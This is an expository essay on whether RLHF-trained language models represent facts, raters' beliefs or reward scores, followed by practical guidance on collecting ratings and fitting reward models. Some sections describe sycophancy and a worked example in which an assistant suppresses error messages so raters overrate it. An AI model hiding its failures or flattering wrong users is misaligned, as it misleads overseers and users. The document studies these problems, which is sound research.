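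Coelho Mollo and Millière's best evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained to predict moves from written records of Othello games, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They still found internal states that encoded what was on each square. In a follow-up, Nanda and colleagues identified directions in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) that stood for "mine", "yours" and "empty". When they altered the activations so that a piece changed from "yours" to "mine", the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. So the model was using these states, and Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the states had the function of tracking the board.

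Othello is a favourable case because it has strict rules and only a few kinds of thing to represent, as the researchers acknowledge. But it is a weak test, because the list of moves completely determines the position on the board, so a state that tracks the board always agrees with one that summarises the list. Vaccines and capital cities, by contrast, can change while every text about them stays the same.

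Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a finding by Merullo and colleagues about how some models answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the model adds a vector to the one for "Poland", which leads to the output "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same vector in other prompts, "China" tended to lead to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. The relations among the model's states seem to mirror those between countries and their capitals.

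Such a match proves little by itself. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog doesn't represent asteroids, because the match has nothing to do with its success in catching flies. Williams therefore asks whether a match helps explain why a model succeeds at its task. To answer that, he first has to determine what the task is.

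Suppose Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków. The news hardly spreads, people keep writing "Warsaw", and nobody retrains the model, so it keeps answering "Warsaw". That answer still succeeds if the model's task is to predict likely text, but it fails if the task is to name the capital.

Williams uses a model's training history to decide whether its false answers are errors. Pretraining compares the predicted token with the one in the text, regardless of whether the text is true, so a model with only this history makes no error when it gives the false answer "Warsaw". In RLHF, raters reject false answers at least partly because they are false, so a model with this history can have the task of answering correctly, and its "Warsaw" is an error.

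This verdict concerns the whole model's task, and the states inside the model could still be about something else. Williams points out that a pretrained model might represent the real capitals but give wrong ones when it continues a text by someone who is bad at geography. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about pretraining, that model could contain a mistaken state about Poland and still predict the text perfectly.

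Williams doesn't discuss one complication. In his story most people haven't heard about Kraków, so presumably most raters haven't either. If developers collected new ratings the next day, the raters would approve of "Warsaw". That answer is an error only if the original training selected for truth. If it selected for agreement with raters, the model is still doing what it was selected to do.

### A late and small adjustment

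Grindrod's doubt about such a marginal stage of training applies directly to the argument from post-training, because models were already impressive before anyone trained them on ratings.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. A simple animal can have states that are about things, while a complicated machine might produce excellent text without having any. A stage of training matters if it gives states a new standard of success, even if it adds little to performance.

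Biology supports this reply, because late selection can change what an old structure is for. A penguin's flippers descend from wings, and the basic limb is much older than swimming penguins, but the flippers are no longer for flight. Some philosophers explain this by saying that recent selection determines function. Fine-tuning has also become more central to what models can do since 2023, as Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2026, so calling it "marginal" is less accurate than it was.

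But if only post-training gives states their functions, as their reply holds, then only the states it affected have them. An assistant might then have states about flu jabs, which raters checked, and none about the wages of Victorian lighthouse keepers, which nobody asked about, even though it answers questions on both in the same way. One could avoid this awkward result by accepting the argument from pretraining, or by showing that training on some subjects creates a general mechanism for accuracy that the model uses on others. Experiments on trained models could test whether training does this.

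### What raters believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses teleosemantics to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then shifts what they represent towards human beliefs expressed in texts and ratings.

The rater who wrongly believes that the vaccine causes flu shows why this is plausible. The rating would change if the rater's belief changed, but not if the facts about the vaccine changed while the belief stayed the same, so the vaccine affects training only through what people think about it.

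The fact that raters' beliefs come between the vaccine and the model doesn't show that the model represents those beliefs. Light comes between the fly and the frog, and we don't conclude that frogs represent light. Neander's condition about means and ends is more helpful, but it seems to favour the critics. A frog that responded to the right pattern of light when there was no fly would get nothing to eat. But when a rater is mistaken, a policy gets full reward for agreeing and none for telling the truth. So as far as the training algorithm goes, tracking the vaccine is a means of matching the rater's belief.

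Developers can reverse this order. They can choose raters who know about medicine, give them sources to consult, throw out batches of ratings that conflict with known facts, and decline to release models that do badly on factual tests. Developers who do this are using the raters' beliefs as a means of reaching the truth. If these decisions help explain why a state is in the released model, the state has been selected by both the raters and the developers, and the developers' selection, which governs the raters', favours truth. Whether RLHF selects for truth or for agreement therefore depends on how developers run it. A team that hires anonymous raters, gives them no sources and never checks the results has little basis for claiming that its model's states are about vaccines.

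A model could be competent whichever side of the disagreement is right. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world. A model whose states were about well-informed people's beliefs would give nearly the same answers as one whose states were about the facts. Their answers would differ where those people are wrong.

### Contact borrowed from raters

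Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes a more radical objection. He accepts that training selects some internal states over others but asks what those states are tested against. The frog's states are tested against the world, because it goes hungry if they are wrong, whereas a language model's are tested only against people's judgements of its text. The raters are in touch with the world, but the model receives from them only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. He concludes that the model borrows its connection with the world from the raters, and compares it to a map drawn from other maps. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds a related worry, that models have access to truths about the world only through the humans who supply texts and ratings, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

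The reply from second-hand knowledge applies here too. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the connection depends on people, but how a state got its content is a different question from whether it has any. A creature's state can also be about the world even if the creature doesn't suffer the consequences of its own mistakes. A sniffer dog that has never been near an explosion gets a biscuit when its handler thinks it has found explosives. Its state still seems to be about explosives, or at least about their smell.

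The dog can smell the suitcase, though. Cojocariu argues that the frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, but a language model's states don't change with the world in this way. He imagines settlers who bring an Earth-trained model to Mars. To them, "outside" soon means a deadly vacuum and their talk of weather is about dust storms, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air.

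The suggestion is terrible, but it doesn't show that the model's states lack content. A settler who had slept through the whole journey might say the same thing on waking. He would be wrong about conditions outside, which is possible only if he was talking about them. Losing touch with the world makes a state out of date, as in the Warsaw case, but the state still has content. Many current assistants can also search the web or read instrument output, which gives them some of the live contact that Cojocariu finds missing.

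He himself thinks a connection with the world has to grow from an organism's experience of it, before any language. He infers that no evaluation in language could distinguish a system with this connection from one that had merely mastered language. If he is right, no choice of raters or reward model could give a text-trained model any contact with the world. His view therefore does little to help us decide whether the model's outputs are about the vaccine or the raters' opinions.

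### A duplicate with no history

If content depends on history, two identical systems can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière adapt a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact double of a person. Suppose someone fills a new model with random numbers that happen to match the parameters of a fully trained assistant exactly. The duplicate would give the same accurate answers about flu jabs, but on this view its states would be about nothing, which many people find hard to believe.

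Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this result. Nothing selected the duplicate's states, so nothing makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. But they add that even a short period of fine-tuning would start to give its states functions. They also consider a model that has only been pretrained and matches the finished assistant by luck. If their argument from pretraining works, this model has whatever content pretraining gave it but lacks the content the assistant got from ratings.

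Nobody will ever come across such a duplicate, and an ordinary copy of a model file isn't one, because it results from the original's training. But the case raises the practical question of whether a model's past is what we should care about. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that it isn't, because people who study a model's internal states usually want to know how these help it do the job people now use it for. The paper therefore bases content on "deployment functions". If people design, deploy or use a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, whatever task it was trained on. The function of a part of the chatbot is whatever that part does that helps answer them.

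A part can have a function even if the engineers don't know the part exists. Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function because it served the purpose people made the concrete for. By the same reasoning, the lucky duplicate would have states about vaccines as soon as somebody used it to answer medical questions.

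This account is attractive for engineers, but it has two problems. Teleosemantics was meant to explain how some things come to be about others without assuming that anything already is, but deployment functions depend on people's intentions, which are already about things. The account also allows content to change without any change to the model. If a company repurposes a medical assistant to write whatever will keep users talking, states that once represented side effects might come to represent what frightens people. That may correctly describe what the states are now for, but it makes deployment functions a poor guide to what the training did.

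### Selection by the score

In the usual form of RLHF, the reward model's scores select the policy's states after the raters have finished their work. Nearly everyone in this debate writes as though the raters did the selecting. That is roughly true in the simplified case with truthful judges, because DPO adjusts the model directly from the judges' choices and has no separate reward model. Williams mentions the reward model but treats it only as a stand-in for the reviewers.

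This leaves out a step that is important to a theory based on selection. The policy is trained on the reward model's score and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and neither has a term for the vaccine, anyone's belief or any rating. Once the reward model is fixed, all three could change without altering the policy's parameters.

Suppose there are 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and raters believe the true answer on 90 of them. On 95 questions, the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that raters believe. The five exceptions are all questions on which the raters are right. A policy that always gives the true answer gets the higher score on 85 questions, one that always gives the answer that raters believe gets it on 95, and one that predicts the reward model perfectly gets it on all 100. Training therefore favours the last policy, but only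 by a small margin, and all three policies give the same answers on 85 of the questions. To gain from the five exceptions, a policy must also have some state that predicts them. A policy that has already learned a lot about a subject such as vaccines in pretraining may learn to use that knowledge long before it learns anything about the exceptions.

The order of events is one reason to hesitate to say that the policy's states are all about the score. Light reaches the frog before its brain state occurs, but a score arrives after the policy has written its answer. A state can carry information about a future score, as a dog's excitement can predict a biscuit, but the policy has to learn this, and many of its states may carry no such information.

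A desire for food leads to movements, then to eating, then to nourishment and eventually to more offspring. If we always chose the last effect, the one closest to natural selection, every desire would be a desire for offspring. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Papineau avoids this by choosing the effect that is specific to the state. Every useful state in a policy helps to raise the score, but the state behind the flu answer may be specific in having raised it by tracking the facts about flu jabs. Another state may have raised it by tracking the length that the reward model happens to score highly, and that state is much more plausibly about the score. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggested in 2026 that a model might track features that matter for reward but don't match human concepts.

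The right answer may therefore differ between states. Extending the Kraków story shows how the candidates differ. Suppose a state leads the assistant to answer "Warsaw", and nobody retrains the assistant after the capital moves. At first, no rater has heard the news. Then the raters hear it but must mark answers by an old atlas. Next, the developers drop the atlas but keep the old reward model. Finally, they fit a new reward model to new ratings.

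| What the state represents | No rater has heard | Raters know but mark by the old atlas | Raters mark by what they know, old reward model | New reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw is the capital | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Raters believe that Warsaw is the capital | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Raters would choose "Warsaw" | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Warsaw" gets the higher score | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

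The assistant gives the same answer throughout, so we can't tell from its behaviour in this story which row is correct. We have to look at why the state survived training and what the policy uses it for.

The case that training ties a model to the world is strongest when answers scored well because they were true. That requires raters who knew the answers or could look them up, and a reward model that learned to favour true answers. It also helps if developers used several graders with different weaknesses, such as doctors, an automatic check against a medical database and a series of new reward models. The facts about the vaccine might then explain all the rewards, which no single grader's opinion does. Such a model resembles Dretske's creature, which learns new ways to detect the same thing.

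A state in the policy is more plausibly about the raters' beliefs than about the world when the raters shared a mistake and the state matches it. If most raters thought that antibiotics cure colds, and the state follows this belief even though other states in the policy carry the correct information, the facts don't explain why training kept it. The state is more plausibly about the ratings than the beliefs when instructions or habits made raters choose answers they didn't believe. If raters chose an answer they knew was false because it was kind, a state that predicts such choices is about what raters choose.

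A policy's outputs are most plausibly about the score when two conditions hold. The policy has trained for a long time against one unchanging reward model with a quirk that no rater shares, and it has a state that predicts the quirk and uses that state to choose between answers. Without such a state, a high score is only an effect of what the policy does.

How a model behaves in new circumstances is good evidence on this question but doesn't settle it alone. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, some of which inherit a state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it, so each morning they climb a hill to look at red things, and this happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley. The trait spreads for that reason alone. If someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would walk up to it. The target of their behaviour is red. On Neander's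 theory the state also represents red, but on Millikan's it represents a place without predators, and the kimu at the flag are mistaken. An assistant that says something false about the vaccine because its reward model favours it could likewise have approval as its target and still have states that misrepresent the vaccine.

### Strengthening one correspondence at a time

Williams proposes an experiment that could show whether a model relies on a correspondence with countries' real capitals or with the statistics of word use. It needs cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". The experimenter picks a layer and adjusts its activations so that the relations among them match the real capitals more closely, and separately adjusts them to match the word statistics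 more closely. If the first change improves the model's performance more than the second, the model was relying on the correspondence with real capitals. In that case, weakening the match with the real capitals should also reduce performance more than weakening the match with the word statistics.

A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Williams describes, came close to this. They trained probes, small programs that read information out of a model's activations, to recover the latitude and longitude of cities from two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Then they pushed the activations towards or away from the values the probe associated with each city's true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, and pushing them closer helped a little. So the models were using something that matches real geography, but Chen and colleagues didn't test the rival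 possibility that it corresponds to word statistics. Neither model had been through RLHF, and on Williams's account a model without RLHF succeeds when it predicts likely text. He therefore thinks they should have measured how probable the answers were in text, not whether they were true.

A full test of an RLHF-trained assistant would compare four structures: the facts, raters' beliefs, raters' choices and the reward model's scores. For example, if raters rank a set of treatments differently from the medical evidence, the experimenter could shift the assistant's activations toward the ranking the evidence supports in one run and toward the raters' ranking in another, then see how each change affects its answers.

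The test's verdict could depend on how success is measured, as Williams acknowledges. He measures an RLHF-trained model by the truth of its answers because he has already concluded that its task is to track the truth. Someone who thinks its task is to please raters would measure approval instead. The test can show which correspondence helps with a given task, but it can't establish which task the model has. An experimenter can at least report the effects on truth, approval and score. If bringing a state closer to the raters' mistakes raised approval and the score, while bringing it closer to the evidence changed hardly any answers, it would be hard to argue that the policy uses the state as a guide to medicine.

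Such an experiment needs a record of what the raters believed about each treatment when they chose between answers. A pairwise comparison doesn't include these beliefs, which are hard to reconstruct later, so whoever collects the ratings has to ask about them at the time.

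## Collecting ratings that measure the intended concept

Ratings are reliable if another rater, or the same rater a week later, would give the same judgement. They have construct validity if they measure the intended concept, such as accuracy, and not something else that raters respond to. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, just as bathroom scales that always show four kilos too much are consistent but wrong.

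*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains how ratings can be reliable without being valid. When developers ask which answer is more helpful, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will choose consistently, so repeating the question won't expose the misunderstanding. The second rater will pick the warm, false answer about the flu jab every time. If all the raters take "helpful" to mean supportive, they will also agree with one another.

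An experiment with spoken answers suggests how much the two properties can differ. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group read pairs of AI answers and another group listen to the same answers. Average ratings were fairly reliable within each group, but the two groups favoured the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Many of these pairs were close, and the groups agreed more often where the preference was clear. Still, the words were identical, so at least one group was responding to something besides the words.

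### Choosing what to ask, and whom

How much raters agree depends partly on the question they are asked. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people who judged the similarity of pairs of AI answers agreed more about form than about meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.61 for form and 0.33 for meaning. A team that picks its questions by how well raters agree may therefore end up measuring whatever is easiest to see. For example, raters may agree less about which answer makes fewer false claims about flu jabs than about which has clearer headings, but only the first question is about accuracy.

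Raters can compare two answers or score each one on a scale. A score shows how much better one answer is, but people use scales inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in PRISM, a public collection of rated conversations with language models, who gave the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Raters comparing two answers don't have to remember what 50 points meant last time. The order of the answers can matter, though. Broukhim and colleagues found that raters scored the second answer they saw about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, so developers should randomise the order. The two methods can also conflict, as in classic experiments on choice where people picked A over B and then gave B the higher number.

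The right rater depends on the concept being measured. A nurse can judge whether an answer about the flu is accurate, but only the person who asked can say whether it was comforting. Broukhim and colleagues compared the scores that PRISM participants gave in their own conversations with scores from outsiders who read the same text, and the averages differed by less than half a point. Outsiders may therefore be adequate substitutes when the questions are everyday ones, although two groups can have similar averages and still prefer different answers.

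Raters also need a way to check what they read. A developer can give them the official vaccine leaflet and time to read it, offer "I can't tell" as an option, and ask them what they believe about the disputed claim before they choose.

Asking raters afterwards why they chose an answer is less informative. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and their justifications on those trials were as long as the ones they wrote for answers they had actually chosen. Ordinary data collection doesn't involve swapped answers, and missing a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary. But the result suggests that a fluent justification is weak evidence of why someone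 chose an answer.

If two answers seem equally good, forcing a rater to choose produces a label that means little. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) let participants call an answer "much better", "slightly better" or "about the same". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer 74% of the time where they had first said "much better", but 59% where they had said "slightly better". The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" pairs. This gives cleaner data, but it could remove the cases that accuracy depends on. Two health answers may be identical except for one wrong dose, and a rater in a hurry might call the correct one slightly better. A developer who cares about accuracy should have an expert check such pairs before dropping them. Keeping every rater's vote, not only the majority verdict, also leaves more options for combining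 the votes into one score.

### How often raters agree

The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time in 2022, and later figures are similar. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% on a sample of 300 comparisons. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement is lower on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, and Wu's participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. These projects used different tasks, and a project with many easy pairs will get a higher figure.

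The percentages also need a baseline, since two people who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree half the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the research reports, the chance-corrected agreement is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.43, so the experts got less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The correction matters even more when raters nearly always give the same verdict. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a test of how AI systems use stored preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of items. Both approved almost everything, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, and kappa was slightly below zero. The 97.75% agreement therefore gives no reason to think that they would agree about which items were faulty.

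Averaging over several raters makes a measurement more reliable. Suppose a share ρ of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between the answers, and the rest from the raters and from noise. The reliability of an average over k raters is then

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Broukhim and colleagues estimate ρ at 0.24 for text. That gives a reliability of about 0.56 for the average of four raters and 0.74 for nine, compared with 0.24 for a single rater. However, averaging removes only errors that raters don't share, so if nine raters all believe that the flu vaccine causes flu, their average rating will be very reliable but will still reflect that mistake.

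### Slips, unsettled opinions and real differences

Two raters may disagree because one clicked the wrong button, because one had no settled view, or because they value different things. The stored choices look the same in each case. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the standard method treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference. It proposes that changes in a rater's state may explain some of the labels.

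Developers can catch some carelessness with trick items. About 9% of Broukhim and colleagues' text raters preferred a nonsensical answer to a coherent one, and the researchers excluded them. Developers can also repeat items to check whether raters are consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people agreed with their own earlier choices only 68% of the time, so some disagreement between raters presumably arises because individual raters are inconsistent. In the similarity judgements, by contrast, raters reproduced their exact score for meaning on 19 of 24 repeated items, even though they often disagreed with each other. With so few repeats, this is only weak evidence that each rater had a steady standard that the others didn't share.

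Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 cases, such as a reply to "Hello", the rater had nothing to form a real preference about. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One rater scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only four cases looked like confusion or careless reading. These categories depend on the researchers' interpretation, but they also report that raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

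In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful various requests are, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower, out of 100, than the other half. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts weren't necessarily better, since someone who rates every request as extremely harmful is perfectly consistent.

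Some questions have no single right rating. The experts who compared research reports agreed more on law (κ = 0.50) and science (0.48) than on daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). When raters disagree about whether the injected flu vaccine contains live virus, the developer can look up the answer. But whether the reply should open with some sympathy is partly a matter of taste, so more checking won't settle the disagreement, and a majority vote would only hide it.

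### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

Raters also reward features that have little to do with the intended concept. Broukhim and colleagues found that longer answers got higher scores, and that the effect was stronger in text than in audio. Some long answers deserve their higher scores because they contain more useful information. A developer could measure the effect of length alone by showing raters a short and a padded version of the same content.

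Confidence is harder to separate from accuracy, since people who know a subject often sound sure of themselves. Raters can mistake a flat assertion for knowledge, as happened in one of Wu's swapped trials. A participant had chosen a hedged explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The justification page instead showed an answer flatly stating that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". One case can't show how common the effect is, but developers could measure it by giving raters the same claims in hedged and unhedged wording, including some false claims.

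The most studied of these biases is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they are wrong. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants and suggested that human preference data might be partly responsible. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this explanation on three public datasets. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. (On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.)

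In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of this preference for agreement was appropriate, because users are often right. The datasets differed in the cases that matter most for sycophancy, where the user is wrong. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

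Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people have no general preference for flattery, and that the bias depends on the claims, the raters and the instructions. The instructions are a plausible cause of the variation between datasets, since Chatbot Arena voters may simply pick what they like, but the datasets differ in too many ways to be sure. A dataset can also encourage sycophancy even if no rater is biased. If its users are nearly always right, raters will rightly prefer agreement, and a model may learn to agree with users in general. Even a small bias matters because optimisation can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if the reward model on average scores agreement with a false belief above correction, even light training with that reward model makes such agreement more common.

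### When raters see only part of the work

In the experiment where a robot hand only seemed to hold the ball, adding more evaluators would have made the ratings more consistent but wouldn't have corrected them, because everyone would have watched the same video. A second camera might have fixed the problem.

Lang and colleagues define this kind of error precisely. Let G be the true value of what the system did, and G_obs the value a rater would expect it to have after seeing only part of it. The over-estimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive, and zero otherwise. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it has a higher average over-estimation error and also looks better to raters. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. Scott Emmons, a co-author, explains in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that a system still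 counts if it arrives at the behaviour by trial and error.

We can put numbers on their example of the software assistant that hides error messages. The assistant has installed some graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second program, CUDA. The attempt succeeds half the time. The assistant can leave error messages on or suppress them, and the rater sees only a log.

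| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Both installations | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed openly | Drivers, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA not attempted | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |

A rater who sees only the drivers in the log can't tell the last two rows apart. If they seem equally likely, the rater values the log at (−5 + 1) / 2 = −2. The open attempt is worth (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. The attempt with hidden errors is worth (11 − 5) / 2 = 3, but the rater values it at (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 because they overestimate each hidden failure by 3 points. So the worse behaviour gets the better ratings. The open attempt would get the better ratings only if the rater were more than five-sixths sure that a log with only the drivers conceals a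 failure.

Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that such a log conceals a failure. The assistant should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the rater values this at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. The rater correctly values an open attempt at −2.5, so it gets the best ratings although it will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the policy does worse work to avoid looking bad. Emmons compares it to a child who keeps carrying a broom through the living room so his parents can see him cleaning.

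Mistakes like these are more dangerous than random slips because they follow a pattern that a model can learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator's errors during training are learnable, every agent that meets the paper's definition of robustly capable will report what the evaluator would believe instead of the truth.

### Correcting for what raters believe

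If developers knew that an evaluator thought the robot hand was holding the ball, they could attribute the approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball. Lang and colleagues built a method on this idea, which assumes that developers know how likely a rater thinks each possible course of events is, given what the rater saw. The method then looks for the values that would lead someone with those beliefs to give those ratings. They tried it with a simulated rater on four toy problems where ordinary RLHF had chosen a suboptimal policy, and it found the best policy in three.

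It missed only the CUDA case in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. Both are really worth 11, but if the rater thinks they are equally likely, values of 9 for an open success and 13 for one with errors suppressed fit the ratings just as well. With those values, suppressing errors seems to be worth (13 − 5) / 2 = 4 and an open attempt (9 − 4) / 2 = 2.5. Collecting more ratings of such logs would never rule out those incorrect values.

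People don't usually assign probabilities to whole sequences of events, so Lang and Forré instead model raters' beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security flaw. Their method can work even when raters make mistakes, but raters must sometimes notice each feature that matters. Suppose a rater reviews four pieces of code and misses the only security flaw. The ratings then don't show how much the rater dislikes flaws, and even a reward that favors flaws would fit them. If the developers add a fifth piece with a flaw that the rater does spot, they can work out the rater's values, even though the rater still misses the first flaw.

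This approach requires developers to know which features raters care about and to what extent each rater believes each feature is present. It also assumes that a rater's overall judgement is a simple sum over the features. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result, provided the kind of ambiguity in the CUDA example is absent. To get the beliefs in practice, Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model's internal states as the features. They would then prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and weaker version of it, in the hope that it would miss what people miss. They call this part speculative and have not tested it. A model can imitate a rater's answers without its internal states resembling the rater's beliefs.

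For a simple factual matter, it is easier to ask raters what they believe. Before showing the two flu answers, a developer can ask each rater whether the injected vaccine contains live virus. If a rater says yes and then prefers the false answer, the developer can provide the leaflet and repeat the comparison. If a rater says no and still prefers the false answer, the developer should recheck the wording of the task instead. Because the question may make raters think harder about accuracy, some of them should compare the answers without being asked it.

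## Fitting a reward model and reading its scores

After collecting ratings, a developer uses them to fit a reward model, which scores any answer to any prompt, including the many answers that no rater will see. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The scores summarise how often people choose one answer over another, but those choices leave much about the scores undetermined.

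### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a strength. If A has strength 4 and B has strength 1, raters choose A over B four times out of five. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength as the score s, which gives

P(A chosen over B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where σ is called the logistic function. With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

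Suppose raters see three answers to "Can a flu jab give you flu?" and compare each pair 30 times.

| Pair | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Short accurate answer, long accurate answer | 20 | 10 |
| Long accurate answer, warm false answer | 20 | 10 |
| Short accurate answer, warm false answer | 24 | 6 |

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce all three rows. The scores are therefore log 4, log 2 and log 1, or about 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

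A computer finds such scores by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is

−log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected)

At the fitted scores, a rater who picks the short accurate answer over the false one adds 0.22 to the loss, and a rater who picks the false one adds 1.61. Each comparison also pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer. The 24 choices of the accurate answer each push with a force of 0.2, and the 6 choices of the false answer each push the opposite way with a force of 0.8. Both add up to 4.8, so they cancel and the gap between the scores doesn't change.

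Real counts rarely fit this neatly. If the short accurate answer had beaten the false one only 20 times out of 30, no three scores would reproduce the table. The best fit would predict 61% for the first two rows and 72% for the third, though the true share was 67% in all three. It would still match each answer's total number of wins. For example, the short accurate answer would have won 40 of its 60 comparisons, and the fitted scores would predict 40. The totals match whenever each answer has its own score, which becomes important when raters differ.

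In a real dataset, raters seldom compare the same two answers twice, so the reward model can't estimate a separate score for each answer. It has to calculate scores from features that answers share. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the simplest version. A pretrained language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of that list. Ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the lists for chosen and rejected answers then gives the weights. Developers usually adjust the language model as well. According to Lambert, they mostly go through the ratings only once, because a model trained on them repeatedly starts to overfit.

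### What the numbers mean

Adding 10 to every score for the flu question wouldn't change the reward model's predictions, and neither would adding a different amount to the scores for each prompt. Raters never chose between a flu answer and a sonnet, so if the best flu answer scores 1.4 and the best sonnet about autumn scores 5, that doesn't show the assistant is better at sonnets.

These offsets do no harm in the usual training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and training includes the KL penalty. But the offsets distort comparisons of scores across prompts, such as a search for an assistant's weak subjects among its lowest scores. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, but this is only a convention.

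The offsets also explain why an answer that scores 2 isn't twice as good as one that scores 1. Adding 10 to every score gives the same two answers 12 and 11. Only the gap of 1 is meaningful, and it means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other.

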